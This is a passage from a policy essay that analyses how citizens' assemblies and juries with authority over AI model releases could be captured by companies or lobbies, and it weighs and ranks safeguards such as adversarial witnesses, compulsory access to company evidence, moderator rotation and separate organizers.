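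The proposal can fail even if nobody captures the assembly, because participants may suspect that somebody has. Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 6, and slowing down while its rivals race at 0. It should slow down only if it thinks the others are at least 60% likely to do the same. After a favourable report, it would put that chance at 90% if it knew the assembly was honest, and at 40% if it knew the assembly had been captured. It would then slow down as long as it thought capture was less than 60% likely. But if it valued slowing down while its rivals race at -10, it would need to think the others were at least 80% likely to slow down, and it would race if it thought capture was more than 20% likely. Governments that see AI as a matter of national security probably resemble the second case. The US and Chinese governments would each have to trust whoever ran the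 lottery and chose the experts.

Frazier's council would have a narrower task, which should make it harder to steer, but AI companies would help set its choices. The candidate constitutions would come from AI companies, research organizations and any member of the public with 100,000 electronic signatures. Government and industry experts would write the training materials for a three-month briefing, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would probably vet them. The center would also analyse the candidate constitutions and could reconvene the council to suggest amendments.

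Members could therefore choose freely among constitutions that all suited the industry. A company that wanted more candidates could also help an apparently independent group collect signatures, as California's Democrats used local groups to submit testimony. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to Landemore, so signatures from one in every 9,000 users would be enough. A company would not have to defeat its rivals, since only one of the three constitutions would need to be its own. Companies could still refuse the terms and give up federal contracts, although Frazier expects few to do so. Members would serve for two years, which is long enough for lobbyists to get to know them.

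One Project's proposal would give citizen panels the most power. Its Global AI Assembly, modelled on the UN's nuclear agency, would combine citizens' assemblies with a permanent technical body that turns their goals into enforceable standards. The institution would also hold enough voting shares in AI companies, on the public's behalf, to govern them. The assemblies' members would have no donors, as One Project says, but the technical staff would stay while the members changed and would decide what each goal meant in practice. Existing governments would do most of the enforcing, through controls on chips, for example. A company that lost in the assembly could lobby those governments, as French industry did after the climate convention. One Project describes the French convention's recommendations as binding, although the government weakened or dropped most of them.

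Another proposal, *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, would use parallel citizen juries to oversee advanced AI and asserts that random selection "shields against capture". Landemore's own August plan would give citizens less power, since its final document would not be legally binding, but it is more candid about the companies' influence. AI companies would use their chatbots to consult huge numbers of people within months, and slower online deliberations and citizens' assemblies would then correct the result. She acknowledges that the models are not neutral and that a few companies would control them, so she wants people to check the models' summaries and the United Nations to convene the last assembly.

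### Which decisions to leave to others

An assembly could also be a poor choice for some AI decisions even if nobody tried to influence it. Xiyue (2026) distinguished four tasks in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an August post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Xiyue thinks assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue argues that they should not diagnose a technical failure, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge, and sharing the details with members could be dangerous. In an emergency, Xiyue thinks officials should act quickly within limits that an assembly set in advance.

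Xiyue does not discuss lobbying, but the two recommended tasks probably differ in how easy they are to capture. Deciding how much risk to accept is the kind of broad question Bagg considers easy to steer. Reviewing whether a company or an official stayed within agreed limits is closer to the narrow cases he would give to oversight juries. But jurors would need records of what happened, and in a case about an AI model, the company under review would hold most of them.

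## Safeguards for a citizen body with authority over AI

Suppose a law lets 150 citizens drawn by lot decide whether a company may release a new AI model. They meet for 20 paid days over ten weeks, hear evidence and vote. The company needs 76 votes, and the release is worth $1 billion to it. Opponents of the release have less money but may be just as determined.

Two non-binding documents offer some help to citizen bodies. The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* call for a neutral question, published materials, disclosed funding and protection of members from bribes and lobbying. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2023)6 on deliberative democracy* followed, and the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly calls it the first international standard in the field. Parry, Curato and Dryzek write in *Governance of Deliberative Mini-Publics*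 that the field still has no generally accepted standards, and that people who study and run panels hold five distinct views about what a panel's integrity requires. The OECD drew its principles from comparing existing panels, nearly all of them advisory. The principles don't cover members' later jobs, or what to do when a company holds most of the evidence.

### The lottery

Organizers can ask everyone they select for proof of age, address and similar facts, and ask how they heard about the body. Ireland's random check came too late to stop seven improperly recruited members from voting. If five of the 150 members had lied, a random check of 30 would miss all five about a third of the time, so it makes sense to check everyone before the first meeting. These checks can't verify opinions, and they may drive away people who lack documents or distrust officials, often the people quotas are meant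 to include.

A selection rule such as Goldilocks would limit how much undetected liars gain, although nobody has tested such a rule against people who actually lie. The software is cheap, and the rule makes volunteers' chances of selection only slightly less equal.

High pay and a right to take time off work could protect the lottery against a campaign that urges its supporters to volunteer. Suppose organizers invite 30,000 people, including 100 supporters of a campaign group, and the group persuades half of its 100 to volunteer. If 6% of the others accept, the group can expect about 4 of the 150 seats. If pay and leave raise the others' acceptance rate to 30%, it can expect fewer than one. We don't know whether pay would raise acceptance that far. The OECD recommends payment for a different reason, to include people who could not otherwise attend. Paying 150 members $500 a day for 20 days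 would cost $1.5 million, which is small compared with the value of the decision. Compulsory service would work better, and courts already use it, although few trials last 20 days.

### Moderators

Junius points out in *How mini-publics deal with the challenge of elite manipulation* that skilled moderators, expert testimony and balanced briefings improve discussion but also give powerful groups a way to manipulate it. So organizers can't make a body safer just by removing the people who guide it.

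With 15 tables of ten, organizers could assign moderators to tables at random each day. This costs almost nothing, and organizers in São Tomé did something similar for their national consultation. It would stop a faction from sending its moderator to the table with the most undecided members. But a biased moderator who changes tables reaches more people, though for less time each, and nobody has measured which arrangement does less damage.

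Rotation also produces data that could expose a biased moderator, if members privately answer the yes-or-no question after every small-group session and a statistician compares each moderator's tables with the rest. By luck alone, the share in favour at a table of ten typically varies by about 16 points, so a moderator who shifts support by 20 points, as the open advocates did at Yale, would not stand out after one session. It would take about nine sessions per moderator to have an 80% chance of finding the biased one among the 15, while keeping the risk of accusing any honest one to about 5%. If people at the same table influence one another, with the correlation of 0.2 assumed for the Yale groups, it would take about 25, or more than one for each day the body meets. Detecting a 10-point bias would take four times as many sessions. Tracking changes in members' answers would be more sensitive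 than comparing the answers themselves, but a subtle bias would probably still go unnoticed.

Organizers could instead split the 150 into three panels of 50, each with its own staff, witnesses and briefing. Luck would rarely make two such panels differ by more than 20 percentage points, so a larger gap would justify an investigation. German planning cells, a type of citizens' jury dating from the 1970s, already use parallel groups, but usually with the same program. Comparing such groups can reveal a biased moderator but not a slanted briefing. Separate programs could reveal both, but would take roughly three times the staff and preparation.

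Recordings would provide a different kind of evidence, as the transcripts did for Michigan's judges. But the OECD wants small-group discussions to stay private, so that members can speak freely and lobbies can't identify who is wavering.

### Evidence

The company would know far more about its model than anyone else involved, so the body would need informed opponents who could challenge the company's claims. Trial courts provide this challenge by letting each side choose witnesses and question the other's, and no safeguard has a longer record in bodies that make binding decisions. Druckman and Nelson's framing experiment also supports this safeguard, as does the failure in Michigan, where both lawyers gave the same wrong advice.

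In a trial, both parties have a duty or a strong motive to argue, but in a hearing on an AI model, the company's opponent might be a small charity. A rival company would be an unreliable substitute, since it might welcome a delay to the model but not a precedent for outsiders inspecting its own. Bagg mentions that regulators already guard against capture by appointing officials to argue for opposing views and by reimbursing people who successfully challenge a decision. The law could combine these methods by creating a public advocate with a budget linked to what the company spends on its case. The company might then try to win over the advocate, for example with the prospect of a job.

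Members also need to be able to call witnesses whom neither side wants to hear. The OECD recommends letting members choose some of the experts and advocates. For a binding decision, members would need a court's power to order testimony, and witnesses would need legal protection, because an engineer with doubts about the model may have signed a confidentiality agreement. The power to order testimony might have helped the Michigan member who spotted the flaw in the voting analysis. But members can use it only if they realize that something is missing.

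Both safeguards depend on access to the company's evidence. Bagg describes "information capture", in which officials who must rely on an industry for information often end up favouring it by default. A law could entitle independent evaluators to test the model, read the company's internal results and interview its staff, with penalties for withholding anything. The access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators in September 2026 is voluntary, so a company could restrict it when the results looked bad. Compulsory access for a citizen body on AI is still only an idea, but American drug companies must give the regulator their trial data before they can sell a medicine, which shows that compulsory access can work in another industry.

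Evaluators with full access could leak trade secrets or dangerous technical details. If members saw only the evaluators' summary, they would again depend on one source, as a grand jury depends on the prosecutor. It would be better to have two evaluation teams with different staff and funders, and to let both the company and the public advocate question them. Two teams would be expensive, and qualified people without ties to AI companies may be hard to find.

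### Organizers

To limit any one organizer's influence, the law could have one institution write the question, another run the meetings, and a third hear complaints, with the power to stop the process. The OECD principles cover part of this. They recommend that a coordinating team at arm's length from the commissioner have the final say on how the process runs, and that in some cases a board of people with different viewpoints oversee it.

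Separation has had mixed results in Ostbelgien, where complaints led to a new moderator but the council has never rejected its staff's shortlist of experts. The institution reviewing the AI body's organizers should therefore see every expert the staff considered and the reasons for each rejection. It would also need its own staff, since it could otherwise come to rely on the people it supervises. This would cost more and slow decisions.

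Organizers also have a financial reason to please clients. *Deliberative Integrity*, a 2024 report by Lucy Parry and Nicole Curato, draws on interviews with 62 people who commission, run, study or promote citizen bodies. Curato says in *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies* that some organizers felt they had to accept projects with too little time or a predetermined outcome because refusing could threaten their finances. The interviews are good evidence of this pressure but can't show how often it changed a panel's result.

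The OECD asks only that organizers disclose who funds them. For the AI body, the law could require every AI developer to pay a fixed fee into a fund that neither the companies nor the government of the day could cut. The organizer could have a single contract of several years with no renewal, so it would not be trying to win the next one. But the body would then lose the organizer just when it had learned the job, and the organizer's staff might start looking for work in the AI industry.

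The law should also say when the body must meet. Otherwise, a company that expected to lose could lobby ministers not to convene it. Saintraint points out that Irish governments can already choose not to convene a citizen body.

### Members

The rules against contacting and bribing jurors could be extended to the 150 members with little new law. Owen and Smith suggest that such measures may rarely be used because their existence deters tampering. This is plausible but hard to test, since successful tampering would also leave few cases to count.

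A contact ban can't stop members from looking things up online. If they behaved like jurors in high-profile English trials, where 12% admitted looking up their case, about 18 of the 150 would research the model during the hearings. The number would probably be higher, because members would have ten weeks to do so and could ask a chatbot about the case, possibly one made by the company involved. Organizers could also ask members to share what they had read, so that both sides could respond to it.

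A register of attempts to influence members would help with contacts that a ban doesn't prevent. Members would have to report any such attempt, and the organizers would publish the reports after the vote. If a lobby had to approach ten members, and each had an independent 0.1 probability of reporting it, the approaches would stay secret with probability 0.35. If the duty to report raised each member's probability to 0.3, secrecy would fall to about 0.03. Nobody has tested such a register. Someone might stage a clumsy approach in a company's name to discredit the company, so reports would need checking before publication.

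Citizen bodies commonly exclude people with a conflict of interest, as in California and Ireland. The AI body could easily exclude employees of AI companies, their suppliers and campaign groups, but excluding investors would be harder. More than half of American families own shares, usually through funds that include large technology companies, so a ban on all investors would leave a very unrepresentative group. A limit on direct holdings would be more sensible. Excluding everyone who had ever worked in technology would also remove the members best able to question the engineers.

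To counter the unspoken promise of a job after service, the law could bar AI firms, their major investors and their lobbying firms from hiring or paying former members for five years. If the body considered ten models a year with new members each time, the list of barred people would grow to 7,500, which a company could check against its payroll. Monitoring members, as Guerrero proposes, would be far more intrusive. Governments already restrict some officials' later jobs, but there is no record of a similar rule for people drawn by lot. The ban should also cover moderators, evaluators and organizers, who are more likely to want such jobs.

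### Where the safeguards conflict

Private discussions and secret votes protect members, but privacy also hides what staff do during table discussions. The law could keep members' words and votes private while requiring organizers to publish everything staff write, a list of every expert they reject and every version of the briefing. Organizers would also record the table discussions, but keep the recordings sealed unless a court or the reviewing institution needed them for a complaint. Researchers have already analysed transcripts of online deliberative polls, so recording many tables is feasible. Members might still speak more cautiously, and sealed recordings can leak.

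*Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (Bouricius, 2013) recommends a secret ballot to deter vote buying. But a secret ballot doesn't stop a company from promising every member a reward if the body approves its model. Suppose the company promises $10,000 each, and each of the other 149 members is equally likely to vote either way. One member's vote would decide the result with a probability of about 0.065, so changing sides would raise that member's expected reward by only about $650. To raise it by $10,000, the company would have to promise each member about $153,000, or $23 million in total. The company could afford that, but 150 people would know about the offer. The secret ballot therefore protects the body mainly by forcing a briber to involve more people.

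Short terms limit grooming but make members depend on the staff. Former members could help, because they know how the staff work. Bouricius suggests that it may be best to draw the people who write the procedures only from former members, much as Ostbelgien draws its council.

Narrow questions create a similar problem. "Did the model stay within the agreed risk limits?" leaves members little to discuss, because whoever wrote the limits has already made most of the decision. It also leaves out other possibilities, such as a limited release. A broader question, such as "May the company release this model?", lets members consider jobs, safety, national security and the company's character, but it gives the staff great influence over what they discuss. Members should therefore be able to return a question as badly framed. In South Australia, the words "if any" in the nuclear waste question gave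 jurors a similar freedom.

A supermajority rule favours one side, and its designers have to choose which. British Columbia's citizens' assembly proposed a new voting system in 2004. It failed in a referendum with 58% support because it needed 60%, according to *Putting the Initiative Back Together*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review. In the AI body, the effect of an 80% rule would depend on what happens when neither side reaches 80%.

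| Rule | Votes the company needs for release | Votes its opponents need to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Release needs a simple majority | 76 | 75 |
| Release needs 80% | 120 | 31 |
| A ban needs 80% | 31 | 120 |

Under an 80% threshold, either the critics or the company could block a decision by winning over only 31 members. A simple majority avoids this, which matters more when both sides have determined supporters. Sending close votes to a referendum would not solve the problem. In California in 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent over $200 million to pass a measure exempting them from treating drivers as employees. In one poll, 40% of yes voters described their vote as ensuring that drivers could earn a living wage, although the measure removed drivers' minimum wage protection.

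### One assembly, several bodies or a jury

Bouricius, a former Vermont legislator, thinks no single body drawn by lot can resolve conflicts like these, so he divides the work among several. He takes his model from Athens, where a council drawn by lot prepared business for the popular assembly and, in the fourth century BC, separate panels drawn by lot had to approve new laws.

In his design, an Agenda Council decides which problems need a law, and citizens can also force a topic onto the agenda by petition. Anyone can then volunteer for an Interest Panel of about twelve people, which drafts a proposal. A Review Panel of about 150, drawn by lot from people willing to serve, holds hearings and turns the drafts into a single bill. A Policy Jury of at least 400 then hears the arguments for and against, and votes by secret ballot without discussion. A Rules Council writes the procedures for all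 these bodies. Its members can't know which future bills a rule will help, so they have less reason to slant it. An Oversight Council hears complaints about biased staff and can probably hire and fire them.

*Democracy Without Politicians* (Bouricius, 2026) develops the idea. According to *lots to rethink* (Lots to Gain, 2026), a newsletter article about the book, about 500 people would have to serve on each jury for a day or two and would hear equal-length arguments from each side.

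For the AI model, the 150 members would become a Review Panel that recommends whether to release it and on what conditions, and a new jury of 500 would decide. The jury would add about 1,000 person-days to the panel's 3,000. It would also reflect the public more accurately. If 55% of the public would support the release after hearing the evidence, a random group of 150 would reject it about 13% of the time, and a random group of 500 only about 1% of the time.

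Like a supermajority rule, requiring both the panel and the jury to approve a model makes a release harder to force through but easier to block. Suppose both would normally reject the model, and the company has an independent 30% chance of changing each one's decision. It would win approval only 9% of the time. If both would normally approve and critics had the same chance of changing each decision, the critics would block the release 51% of the time.

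These figures also hold only if the two bodies are independent. If the same staff briefed both, a lobby could influence both by winning over the staff. Bouricius created the Oversight Council to deal with this danger. But the council's part-time counterpart in Ostbelgien rarely checks its staff closely, and a council drawn by lot to supervise specialists would also have to learn their work.

Bouricius bans discussion in the Policy Jury so that persuasive members can't dominate and the group can't polarize. Deliberative polls showed little polarization, which suggests that this danger is fairly small. But in Tanzania, people who only watched a documentary did not change their opinions, so a jury that only listens might vote according to what a campaign had already led its members to believe. Giving opposing advocates equal time, which the Tanzanian film did not do, would help, but nobody has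 compared a silent jury with one that talks.

Bagg's oversight jury would give members a much smaller task, such as deciding in a few days whether evaluators had shown that a model exceeded a published risk limit, or whether a company had hidden a test result. But AI has few settled limits for a jury to apply, so somebody would have to write them first.

| Design | What a company must do to win approval | Main weakness | Record |
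|---|---|---|---|
| One assembly of 150 | Turn one body, or its organizer | The same staff control everything | Advisory use only |
| Several bodies (Bouricius) | Turn both a panel and a jury, or their shared staff | Favours blockers and needs close supervision | Parts used in Athens and Ostbelgien |
| Narrow jury (Bagg) | Persuade a short-lived jury, or weaken the limits beforehand | Power moves to whoever writes the limits | Trial juries are a close model |

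Combining an assembly with a jury would suit AI best. The assembly could set risk limits before any particular model was waiting for approval, and a jury with compulsory service could then apply them to each model. The industry would still lobby over the limits, but the lobbying could happen in public, and companies with different models would not always want the same limits. The assembly would need to meet regularly, since limits could become outdated within months.

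### Which safeguards deserve priority

The table ranks the safeguards by strength of evidence, strongest first. Their order of importance for the 150-member body is different, because some of the best-supported safeguards address small risks.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Importance for the AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing sides choose and question witnesses | Long use in trials, an experiment on framing, and the failure in Michigan without it | Very high |
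| Bans on contact, with criminal penalties | Long use in trials, with known failures and an unknown success rate | High |
| Draws that limit the gain from lying | Proofs, and simulations on real pools | Low |
| A full record of what staff say and write | Let judges correct Michigan's maps, two years late | High |
| Separate organizers and reviewers | Mixed results in Ostbelgien, and interviews with practitioners | Very high |
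| Checks on details and conflicts of interest | Common practice, with little measurement of the effect | Medium |
| High pay and leave | Recommended for inclusion, untested against capture | Medium |
| Parallel groups and comparison of moderators | Statistical reasoning, and use for other purposes | Medium |
| Legal access to the company's evidence | Precedent in drug regulation, untested for citizen bodies | Very high |
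| Register of approaches and limits on later jobs | Argument only | Medium |

Legal access to the company's evidence would probably matter most, even though its track record is among the weakest of these safeguards. Without it, a public advocate couldn't examine a model to expose a false claim about it, and neither members nor a reviewing institution would know what to ask for. A well-funded opponent to the company would come next, because evaluators' findings are often technical and somebody has to explain why they matter.

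Dividing up the organizers' work should be the third priority, because one compromised organizer can undo several other safeguards, for example by choosing friendly evaluators or giving the company's opponents the worst speaking times. The lottery needs less attention as long as somebody verifies the draw and the members' details, since mobilized volunteers and applicants who lie about their details could expect only a few of the 150 seats.

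This order would change if members served for years and considered many models. Companies would then have time and good reason to get to know them, and limits on later employment would become nearly as important as access to the evidence.
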